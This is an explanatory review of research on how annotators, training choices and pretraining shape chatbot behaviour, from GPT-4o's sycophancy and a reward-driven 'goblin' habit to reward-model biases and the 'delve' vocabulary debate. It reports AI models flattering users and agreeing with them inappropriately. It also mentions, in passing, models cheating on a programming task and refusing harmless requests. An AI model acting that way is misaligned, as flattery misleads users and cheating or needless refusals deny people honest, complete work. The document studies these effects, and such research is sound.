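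After the episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results are good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to offer an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give feedback early. It also promised to announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

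OpenAI's account is good evidence that it trained GPT-4o on users' ratings, since the company has no obvious reason to invent a fact that reflects badly on it. The account is weaker evidence that those ratings caused the flattery, because OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Memory may also have contributed. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, without retraining. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

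Only OpenAI could settle the question. It could train a version of the model for each of the eight possible combinations of the three changes it named, and measure how often each version flatters users. If the versions with the thumbs reward were more sycophantic than otherwise identical versions without it, users' ratings would be a cause. OpenAI could also check how often users gave a thumbs up to unwarranted praise. Neither of its two explanations compares versions with and without the thumbs reward.

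### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. When use rose further with GPT-5.4, staff found that "goblin" was concentrated among users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy". This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as ChatGPT's other responses.

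That concentration could have come from the personality's instructions, which asked for playful language, or from the interests of people who select it. OpenAI therefore compared outputs that the model produced for the same task during reinforcement learning, some with the creature words and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher. Comparing outputs for the same task removes differences between users and prompts, but the goblin outputs may also have been more playful in other ways.

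OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but as mentions of goblins rose with those instructions during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The company also found many mentions of goblins in the supervised fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5, and earlier models had presumably written some of those examples. A later model can therefore learn a habit that was rewarded in an earlier one. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it.

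This is stronger evidence than the GPT-4o account, because OpenAI measured which outputs the reward favoured and followed the habit through training. It still doesn't show that annotators caused the habit. OpenAI did not disclose whether people's ratings, a written rubric or another model produced the Nerdy reward, and a reward can encourage a habit even if no one has judged an answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues demonstrated this with sycophancy. They had a language model turn values such as supportiveness and empathy into grading criteria. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a small Llama model trained on criteria that stressed those values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained on criteria that played them down.

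### From a rewarded feature to a learned habit

A feature that wins more comparisons does not always become more common in the trained model. Sharma and colleagues tested this with Claude 2's reward model, which Anthropic had trained partly on human choices about helpfulness. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Compared with taking a single answer, this reduced two forms of sycophancy: agreeing with a user's mistaken belief and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But Claude 2 repeated these mistakes about authorship more often as its reinforcement learning went on. It was already sycophantic beforehand, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed.

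A preference can also shape a reward model directly. Movva and colleagues trained one on users' votes from Chatbot Arena, and it picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of safety tests; random guessing would have scored 25%. Reversing the labels on 1,000 of the pairs with refusals raised this to 46.2%. This is good evidence that voters' dislike of refusals had shaped the reward model, though the team did not train an assistant with it.

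A reward model may learn a broader preference than annotators meant to express. Community Alignment's annotators strongly rejected answers that emphasised sustainability, but hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since 75% of them described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, sustainability seemed irrelevant to what people had asked. Someone who wanted a cheap weekend in Amsterdam might reasonably reject a list of eco-friendly hotels. A reward model trained on that choice could also give a low score to an answer about sustainability when a user asks for one.

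People may also prefer answers whose effects they would not want. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study in *Science*, led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky, with 2,405 participants. In one experiment, people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Across the experiments, sycophantic answers made participants up to 28% less willing to apologise or try to resolve the conflict, but users still preferred the models that gave them. A thumbs up would have recorded that preference accurately. Researchers would have to ask users again after they had seen how the advice affected the dispute to find out whether they endorsed that preference on reflection.

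## Experiments that change the annotators or the starting model

Researchers test what causes a model's behaviour by training two models that differ in one respect, such as who rated the answers or which model training started from, and comparing how they behave.

### Changing the people

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, varied the annotators. They recruited 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Each participant read five answers that a small model without safety training had given to prompts about gender. For some answers, the team had told the model to respond as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy. Participants rated each answer on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness,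 sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality.

The groups differed modestly on average. According to the paper's summary, men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. This figure compares odds, so if half of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of men would. Black participants' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% above those of White participants, and conservatives' odds were 27% above those of liberals. If the figure for the comparison group were 50%, it would be about 59% for Black participants and 56% for conservatives. Politics and ethnicity made no significant difference to toxicity ratings, and gender made none to ratings of emotional awareness.

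The team then took equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison and used DPO to fine-tune seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as yes or no.

| Groups compared | Quality | Difference in ratings | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | Men's odds of a higher rating 18% lower | 3.4 points less toxic with women's ratings |
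| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | Conservatives' odds 27% higher | 5.0 points more aware with liberals' ratings |
| White and Black participants | Emotional awareness | Black participants' odds 44% higher | 4.7 points more aware with White participants' ratings |

In all three comparisons, GPT-4o-mini gave the better score to the model trained on ratings from the group that judged the answers more harshly. Harsher raters reject more answers, which may give the model more examples of what to avoid. Two experts checked 50 of GPT-4o-mini's judgements and agreed with 85%, but none of the participants rated the trained models. Black participants might have judged the model trained on their own ratings to be the more emotionally aware of the two.

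The differences between groups did not spread to qualities outside the training. For example, the model trained on women's toxicity ratings was no more or less emotionally aware than the one trained on men's. However, the training itself did affect other qualities. In another experiment, models trained only on toxicity ratings gained 6.8 points in emotional awareness, compared with 8.3 points for models trained on emotional awareness directly.

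People within each group disagreed a great deal. Ali and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For toxicity, alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 among both men and women. Across the whole dataset, people who rated the same answer gave it different ratings about 85% of the time. So a model trained on women's ratings does not reflect a view that women share, and knowing an annotator's gender would help little in predicting their rating of a particular answer.

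With so much disagreement, some of the differences between models could come from which individuals were in each group. Participants saw a random selection of 1,761 answers, so two groups in a comparison rated largely different ones. Only 138 participants were Black, which limits the comparison by ethnicity to 690 ratings per group. As the paper describes the training, all seven models learned from the same subsets, so an unusual subset would have affected them all. A good check would be to split one group at random, train a model on each half and measure how much the two models differ. Ali and colleagues report no such comparison.

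The general-knowledge tests give some idea of how much individual models vary for no obvious reason, since no participants had rated responses for knowledge. Qwen3-14B answered 61.4% of 1,000 questions correctly when trained on White participants' ratings of emotional awareness, and 58.8% when trained on Black participants' ratings. The order was reversed for a WizardVicuna model with 3 billion parameters, which scored 21.9% and 24.8% respectively. Averaging over seven models removes much of this variation, so the group differences are probably real, but their exact size is uncertain.

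### Changing what designers do with the ratings

Ali and colleagues also kept the same annotators and changed how the toxicity ratings were processed. The table shows how much each method lowered toxicity compared with the same models before fine-tuning.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five points | −0.242 |
| Every rating, reduced to three points | −0.225 |
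| Every rating except neutral ones, reduced to two points | −0.198 |
| Average rating of each answer | −0.229 |
| Most common rating of each answer | −0.158 |
| One person's rating of each answer, chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only answers that everyone rated the same | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than taking a majority vote, and a five-point scale worked about 22% better than a two-point scale. Taking a majority vote made the reduction in toxicity 0.084 smaller, more than twice the gap of about 0.035 between the models trained on women's and men's ratings.

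The paper concludes that disagreement carries useful information, but the results could also reflect how many examples each method supplies. Keeping every rating gives the model 5,475 judgements, while a majority vote gives at most 1,761. Requiring unanimity would leave roughly 260 answers, so its poor result may be due to a lack of data.

The average and the majority vote are easier to compare, since each gives an answer a single rating, and the average did much better. Each answer had about three raters, and on a five-point scale three people will often give three different ratings, such as 1, 2 and 5. Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random. Their majority vote was therefore often the same as picking one rater's score at random, which would explain why these two methods performed almost equally well. The average of 1, 2 and 5 rounds to 3, which reflects all three opinions but hides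 how far apart they were. Since averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, the benefit may come from counting every rater rather than from preserving their disagreement.

The team created the two-point ratings by converting five-point ratings and discarding the neutral ones, so the result for rating scales shows only what a developer loses by simplifying existing ratings. Nobody in the study used a two-point scale, and people given only two options might judge differently.

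The training method made the largest difference. On a dataset that combined both qualities, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that rewards answers for scoring above the average of several answers to the same prompt, lowered it by 0.020.

In this project, the designers' decisions changed toxicity more than the annotators' gender did, but that result depends on which alternatives the team compared. Men's and women's ratings overlapped heavily. If the team had instead grouped participants by how they rated sexist remarks, the two models would probably have differed more. The models were also small and had little or no effective safety training, so there was plenty of toxicity to remove, and every rated prompt concerned gender. The same choices could have different effects on a large commercial model.

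### Changing the starting model

A reward model usually begins as a copy of a language model, so it may contain preferences that did not come from annotators. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such preferences in ten leading public reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama.

The researchers used exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This finds the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers with certainty, without relying on a sample of model outputs. Earlier work applied this method to two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while the one built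 on Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom".

To test whether this result held more widely, Christian and colleagues used a list of 263 words that psychologists had sorted into two categories. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "friends" and "relationships", concern ties with other people. The team asked 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the best thing, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and communion words lower. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as expected if the scores reflect approval and not just how familiar a word is.

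The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 on Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.4 means a random score from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the scores of the two kinds of reward model overlap a lot. Even the Llama reward models put more communion words than agency words among their ten best answers, 3.67 against 2.33 on average. The Gemma reward models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

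A second word list, of moral terms, gave less clear results. Llama reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma reward models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so some of the other differences may come from a tendency to score certain words highly whatever the question.

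Christian and colleagues then looked for the difference in the language models themselves. As in DPO, the logarithm of the ratio of two models' probabilities can serve as a reward, in this case the one that would turn Gemma into Llama. A raw ratio is misleading for very rare tokens, so the team weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that Gemma gives a token and $q$ is the probability that Llama gives it. If $p$ is one in a billion and $q$ is one in a million, the unweighted difference is 6.9, but the weighted score is only about 0.0000035 because both models almost never give that token. Out of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score, and "Love" came second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes, and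 the gap generally grew with model size.

The two companies had already fine-tuned the chat models in these pairings, so the companies' annotators could have caused the difference. But the team found the same split between agency and communion words in the purely pretrained versions of a small Gemma and a small Llama. At least part of the difference therefore existed before anyone gave feedback on either model.

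### How much preference data it takes

The public reward models differed in several ways besides their starting model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from a Gemma chat model with 2 billion parameters and a Llama chat model with 3 billion, and used the same preference data and training settings for both.

When the two reward models were trained on about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between them was widest at the start. It narrowed as the Gemma model learned to score some agency words higher and the Llama model learned to score some communion words higher. The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, and some of the gap remained at the end.

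The team also trained reward models on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback. The amount of data mattered much more than its source, and it seemed to take roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of the difference between Gemma and Llama. A well-funded developer can obtain that many, as Olmo 3's Think model used about 200,000 pairs, but it is almost 20 times the number of toxicity ratings that Ali and colleagues collected.

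Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen, however, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. Another group's Gemma and Llama reward models also showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs. That group had used a method designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its preferences too. The 100,000 figure applies to only one contrast between two sets of words, and removing every inherited difference could take many more pairs.

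These results are strong evidence that a reward model does more than record annotators' tastes. If the same choices lead to "Love" in one reward model and "Freedom" in another, those choices did not determine which word won. Probably few annotators have been asked to compare one-word answers to such a question. Where the comparisons give no guidance, a reward model has to extrapolate, and it seems to do so from what its starting model had already learned.

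If a developer builds both the assistant and the reward model from Gemma, Gemma's leaning could therefore enter twice, through the assistant's starting probabilities and through the reward. But Christian and colleagues did not train assistants with their reward models, so they did not measure how much of the leaning would reach users. They also tested mostly single words, although earlier experiments with longer answers gave similar results.

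### Demonstrations or comparisons

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed models through SFT and then preference training to see when their positions on contested questions changed. The models answered 550 questions on 11 topics, including whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral towards or opposing the topic, and its labels matched a manual check in 92 of 100 cases. A model's "value" on a topic is the average probability of each of the three positions, so it describes what the model writes, which is enough for this experiment.

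The team fine-tuned two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on one of two sets of demonstrations. WildChat contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and answers. On immigration, a 3-billion-parameter Llama trained on WildChat became 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral, reaching that level within the first 9% of training. The same base model trained on Alpaca became only 1 point more likely to be neutral but 15 points more likely to be supportive. These changes match the training data, in which 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

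Preference training on two standard datasets, HH-RLHF and the synthetic UltraFeedback, changed these positions much less. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that demonstrations set a model's values and that later comparisons rarely change them. But some of the shifts they call minimal are larger than the 15-point shift on immigration that they count as an effect of Alpaca. With UltraFeedback, ordinary RLHF made answers on climate change 20 points more supportive, and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, made them 27 points more supportive.

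Their explanation is that the two answers in a standard pair usually take the same position and differ in style or length, so a choice between them can't favour either side. To test this, the team had a large Qwen model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. The supportive answer always won in one version of the dataset and always lost in the other. Only the verdicts differed between the versions, which makes this a very direct test of causal attribution.

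The outcome depended on the algorithm. On immigration, when the supportive answers won, DPO made the Llama model 53 points more supportive and SimPO made it 15 points more so. Ordinary RLHF, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), changed support by 0 points when those answers won and by −2 when they lost. When the opposing answers won, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, because the earlier demonstrations had made opposing answers rare. RLHF and DPO have the same best solution in theory, but in these runs annotators' choices had almost no effect under PPO. A smaller penalty for moving away from the starting model allowed larger shifts under PPO, so the developer's settings can determine whether annotators' choices have any visible effect.

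Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) found a similar result in much larger models. It compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had gone through only pretraining and SFT. The two kinds were very similar in how they handled ethical dilemmas and in how often they refused harmless requests, complied with harmful ones and cheated on a programming task. The researchers had not expected this, and they warn against assuming that it holds for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini. Because both kinds went through pretraining and SFT, the comparison also doesn't show how much of the behaviour comes from each stage.

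Neither result shows that annotators who write demonstrations determine a model's values, because GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in WildChat and a model also wrote those in Alpaca. The neutral tone that Llama learned from WildChat may come from OpenAI's annotators, the guidelines they followed or something else in GPT-3.5's training. Developers also can't always trace an effect of SFT to the examples that display it. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that removing the examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly.

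### Crossing the factors

The experiments so far changed one factor at a time. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested all eight combinations of starting chat model (Qwen or Llama), feedback dataset (HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback) and training algorithm (DPO or PPO).

They then asked each model what someone should say about something like a friend's bad cake. They told it how many stars the speaker would really give the cake and had it choose among eight phrases such as "not amazing". From many such choices, they estimated how much weight the model puts on giving accurate information, on making the listener feel good and on how the speaker comes across. The method comes from research on human politeness.

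Qwen put more weight on information than Llama with every dataset and algorithm the team used. UltraFeedback raised the weight on information in both models, and HH-RLHF raised the weight on the listener's feelings. But each model shifted from its own starting point, and the two did not converge. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training, much as the gap between Christian and colleagues' reward models narrowed early and then persisted.

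Even this design does not fully separate the possible causes. Qwen and Llama had already been post-trained by their makers, so the lasting difference between the two models could come from earlier demonstrations as well as from pretraining. Murthy and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on the winning answers from its dataset before preference training, so a dataset's effect combines imitating those answers with learning from comparisons. Every PPO run used the same ready-made reward model, so the difference between the two datasets under PPO must have come from their prompts or from imitating their answers.

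*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) uses a simpler exchange, called cross-tuning. It fine-tunes each of two pretrained models on the instruction data originally used for the other, then measures 32 cognitive biases in the resulting models. The biases probably come from whichever the models with similar biases have in common, their pretraining or their instruction data. Murthy and colleagues cite the work as further evidence of how much the base model matters.

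### Why the shares do not add up

Annotators, designers and pretraining have each changed a model's behaviour in at least one of these experiments. The figures above can't show what percentage of an answer comes from each, because they measure different things: toxicity on prompts about gender, the ranks of single words, positions on immigration and tact about cakes.

Even with a single measure, there may be no unique way to divide an effect between the base model and the annotators. Suppose a model gives a certain answer 1% of the time, and switching either the base model or the group of annotators would multiply the odds of that answer by 9. Either change alone raises the answer's share to about 8%, but both together raise it to 45%. Undoing either change then lowers the share by about 37 percentage points. The two losses add up to 73 points, although the total rise was only 44, because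 most of the rise depended on both changes.

In that example, the effects would still add up on a log-odds scale, because each change multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. In real training, the effect of annotators' choices can depend on the designers' choices and on the starting model. The same verdicts moved a Llama model by 53 points under DPO and by none under PPO, and the same preference data gave different rewards in Gemma and in Llama.

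The share of the differences attributed to any one cause also depends on what the researchers vary. If every company used the same base model, differences between base models would explain none of the differences between assistants, even though nearly all of the assistants' knowledge would still come from pretraining. Similarly, the small gap between models trained on men's and women's ratings means that replacing men with women matters little for this kind of prompt, not that annotators matter little in general.

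A better experiment would vary the annotators, the demonstrations, the comparisons and the base model separately. It would need:

- at least two base models whose pretraining contains as little chatbot text as possible;
- two groups of annotators who judge the same answers to the same prompts under the same guidelines;
- demonstrations written by each group, so that one group's demonstrations can be combined with the other's comparisons;
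- the same amount of data, rating scale, way of combining ratings, algorithm and penalty in every run;
- several random samples of annotators from each group and several training runs on each sample.

Comparing models trained on different samples of annotators from the same group would show how much models differ by chance. A difference between groups would count as an effect of who the annotators were only if it were larger than that. New members of both groups should then judge the finished models on new prompts, much as OpenAI tested InstructGPT on annotators who had supplied none of its training data. Annotators should also compare answers that take different positions.

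Collecting the ratings can be inexpensive. Ali and colleagues paid their participants about $6,000 in total, which was about $1.10 each time someone rated an answer on all five qualities. At that rate, having three people from each of two groups rate all 1,761 answers would cost about $11,600. Demonstrations would cost more, because writing a good answer takes much longer than rating one.

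## Vocabulary, dialect and opinions in released models

Outsiders can't retrain a company's assistant with different annotators, but they can study its released models. They can compare a base model with the chat model built from it, an older assistant with a newer one, or a model's answers with the writing and opinions of particular groups of people. The best-known claim about annotators from such comparisons concerns the word "delve".

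### The "delve" hypothesis

In late March 2024, Jeremy Nguyen of Swinburne University of Technology in Melbourne drew attention to ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "delve". About half a percent of articles on PubMed, a database of medical research, contained it, 10 to 100 times the share a few years earlier. In *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, a Guardian column, Hern (2024) suggested that the word came from annotators, whom AI companies hire in countries where many people speak English and wages are low. Hern wrote that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States, and that annotators used it in the examples they supplied, producing a chatbot that "writes slightly like an African".

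The column gives no source for its claim about Nigerian usage, but Nigerians were saying similar things online. In early April 2024, shortly before the column appeared, the investor Paul Graham called "delve" a sign that ChatGPT wrote a text. Pulse Nigeria's *Nigerians blast American influencer for claiming ‘delve’ is only used by ChatGPT* quotes the novelist Elnathan John inviting Graham to visit Nigeria, and another user who said the word is common there when people address a formal gathering.

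Willison (2024) called Hern's idea "a pretty solid theory" but described a different mechanism, in which annotators vote for the best answers. Hern's version requires annotators to write the word themselves, while Willison's only requires them to prefer answers that contain it, which a model may have written.

Both versions depend on the same four claims. The word must be more common in ChatGPT's output than in its pretraining text. Nigerians must use or favour it more than other people do. They must also have done a good share of the annotation for the model in question, and training on their work must have made the word more common in the model's output.

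### Where the extra words could come from

Juzek and Ward (2024) confirmed in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* that ChatGPT overuses "delve". They searched 26.7 million PubMed abstracts for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious reason, such as a new disease. They kept the 21 that ChatGPT-3.5 also overused when it wrote abstracts from short summaries. "Delves" appeared 183 times per million words in ChatGPT's abstracts, compared with 0.21 times per million in PubMed in 2020.

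The favoured words changed from one model to the next. When GPT-4o-mini wrote abstracts from the same summaries, "delves" fell to 23 per million, while "underscore" rose from 18 to 1,365. Juzek and Ward suggest that OpenAI may have intervened, that annotators may have reacted to the overused words, or that their own method may have contributed. Any explanation based on annotators' dialect also has to account for this rapid change.

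To see whether the words came from pretraining, Juzek and Ward counted them in text that ChatGPT was probably trained on. "Delves" appeared 3.2 times per million words in scientific abstracts on arXiv, 0.8 times in a collection of mostly news text and 0.5 times on Wikipedia. These rates are far below ChatGPT's, but OpenAI has not published its training data, so the comparison relies on a guess about its contents.

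They also searched the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words for most of the varieties it covers. They found no evidence that the 21 words were especially common in any variety. This didn't support the Nigerian hypothesis, but the check was weak because a word that occurs a few times per million will appear only a few times in each collection.

Juzek and Ward also tested whether architecture was a cause by comparing Llama 2's base and chat models, which share an architecture. They measured how unpredictable 10,000 human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewritten versions were for each model. ChatGPT's versions were slightly less predictable than the human ones for the base model (scores of 1.633 and 1.616, where higher means less predictable), but more predictable for the chat model (0.886 and 1.051). Something in post-training must have caused this reversal, but it may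 reflect features of ChatGPT's style other than the 21 words. Juzek and Ward still suspect that pretraining data and model design have some influence on vocabulary.

The researchers then asked 201 people in India to choose between pairs of abstracts, one with several of the overused words and one without. The 607 ratings left after exclusions showed no significant preference overall. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, participants chose the version without the overused words about 8 percentage points more often than chance. In the other pairs, they leaned very slightly towards the version with them.

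Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with AI. If so, people recruited in 2024 can't represent annotators who worked before ChatGPT made the word notorious. The paper also acknowledges that ChatGPT had to include the words whether or not they fitted, which may have made those abstracts worse.

### A preference of 52.4%

In their next study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) identified overused words from the models' own output. They gave the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 to the 3-billion-parameter base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 and had both continue the text. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of these more often than the human scientists had in the real second halves. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words,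 and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9.

The largest percentage increases are unreliable because 14 of the top 20 words appeared only once or twice in the base model's 2.3 million words. Two of them, "radar" and "theanine" (a compound found in tea), probably reflect the subjects of a few abstracts. The overall pattern is more convincing, because 28 of the 32 words that other researchers had identified as typical of AI were more common in the Instruct model's text.

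Besides preference training, the Instruct version of Llama differs from the other version in that Meta also gave it instruction tuning, safety training and optimisation for tool use. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause because none of the other steps is known to produce overused words. But Hern's explanation was that annotators used "delve" in the examples they wrote, and models learn to imitate such examples during instruction tuning. Setting instruction tuning aside therefore leaves his version of the hypothesis untested.

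To find out whether people prefer the overused words, the researchers had Llama Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They kept versions of 90 to 110 words and discarded any containing "delve" or another of the 21 words from their first study. They scored each remaining version on how much more often Llama Instruct used the version's words than the base model did. For the experiment, they chose 30 pairs of versions that were similar in length but had very different scores.

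The 400 participants were recruited through Prolific from countries in the Global South where English is an official or widely used language. About 90% were from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. Across 4,039 ratings, they chose the version rich in overused words over the other version 52.4% of the time.

That total leaves out nearly half of the participants. The researchers excluded 158 people for failing attention checks, 11 for completing fewer than ten items and 18 for answering too fast. These exclusions make the ratings more reliable but may make the remaining participants less like annotators. Juzek and Ward suggest that annotators who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. If so, the people excluded for answering too fast may have been the ones who would show this effect most clearly.

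The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The main test gives a p-value below 0.01, but it treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs. The paper also reports a regression that allows for differences between participants and between texts. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 55.5% for the preference. The regression's very small p-value comes from testing whether the preference differs from zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%.

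Participants did not favour every overused word. In pairs where the higher-scoring version contained "nuanced", they chose that version 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the remaining pairs. Their choices therefore don't explain why "nuanced" had the largest increase of any word between the two Llama models. Participants may have recognised it as AI vocabulary, as those in the earlier study may have done with "delve".

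If the 52.4% preference is real, preference training could in theory turn it into a much larger one. But the study doesn't show that the preference comes from dialect, because it had no comparison group from outside the Global South, and readers elsewhere might have made the same choices. Juzek and Ward list age as another possible explanation, since annotators tend to be young and almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots arrived.

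### Llama before and after Remotasks left Nigeria

In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) looked specifically for the influence of Nigerian annotators. Remotasks, an annotation platform owned by Scale AI, cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan in March 2024. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. If Nigerians helped to train Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1, the cutoff created a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one factor and researchers compare the results.

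Chooi had the base and chat versions of both models answer the same two sets of test prompts, then counted bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring words. For comparison, the study used 400,000 words of written Nigerian English and a much larger sample of American English. The measure of how much two collections differ is the Jensen-Shannon distance:

$$d(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

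Here $P$ and $Q$ are the shares of each word pair in the two collections, $M$ is their average, and $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also appears in the RLHF objective. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 for identical collections and 1 for collections with no word pairs in common. If two collections contained only "it is" and "it's", in proportions of 80 to 20 in one and 40 to 60 in the other, the distance between them would be about 0.35.

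Chooi subtracted each model's distance to Nigerian English from its distance to American English. A larger difference means the model is relatively closer to Nigerian English.

| Model | Distance to American English | Distance to Nigerian English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 0.7062 | 0.6913 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 chat | 0.7128 | 0.6946 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.7064 | 0.6915 | 0.0149 |
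| Llama 3.1 chat | 0.7224 | 0.7091 | 0.0133 |

The difference is the same in both base models. Post-training raised it by 0.0033 for Llama 2 and lowered it by 0.0016 for Llama 3.1. The gap between these changes, 0.0049, is a difference-in-differences estimate. Subtracting the base model's value removes what pretraining contributed, and comparing the two families removes any effect post-training has on both. The estimate measures the effect of Nigerian annotators only if the difference would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both models.

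Chooi describes Llama 2 as moving towards Nigerian English, but this is true only relative to American English. Post-training moved both chat models further from both the Nigerian and American collections of human writing, and it moved Llama 2 less far from the Nigerian collection than from the American one. That difference is tiny compared with the distance of 0.66 between the two collections, and the study reports no margin of error for it.

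The finding on contractions is easier to interpret. Chooi looked for word pairs that are more common in the Nigerian collection than in the American one and that post-training had increased more in Llama 2 than in Llama 3.1. The top ten included "it is" and "is not". The opposite list, for American English and Llama 3.1, included "it's a" and "it's not". The pattern fits research that describes formal English in Nigeria as a sign of education. But a survey at one Nigerian institution found that 87% of students used contractions in their writing. Chooi argues that the stigma against contractions still persists, and that a general drift towards formality would have affected both Llama models.

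Genre could explain part of the pattern. All four models are closer to the Nigerian collection than to the American one, including the two base models, which no annotator had trained. The American list also contains "i was" and "and then", phrases one would expect in stories. A model that writes fewer stories and more explanations could therefore appear to become more Nigerian. Chooi calls this a key limitation and found no pair of collections matched by genre.

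The claim that Nigerians worked on Llama 2 is an inference. Chooi considers it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI, and points out that Meta later bought 49% of the company, but Meta could have been a customer without using Scale's Nigerian workers. Meta could also have reused comparisons from before March 2024 to train Llama 3.1. Post-training changed in other ways too. Llama 2 used reinforcement learning from human feedback, whereas Llama 3 used DPO, and Meta may have chosen different demonstrations or asked annotators for a more relaxed style. The Llama 2 model is also larger, with 13 billion parameters compared with 8 billion for the Llama 3.1 model.

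Llama 3.1, which was released after Nigerians lost access, used "delve" itself more often than Llama 2 chat, but the counts are too small to settle anything, as Chooi says. Word pairs containing "delve" appeared 12 times in Llama 3.1's answers and 7 times in Llama 2 chat's. A word in the middle of a text belongs to two pairs, so the number of uses may be about half that. Chooi notes that post-training increased the rate eightfold in Llama 2 and sixfold in Llama 3.1, but the base models' counts were only 1 and 2.

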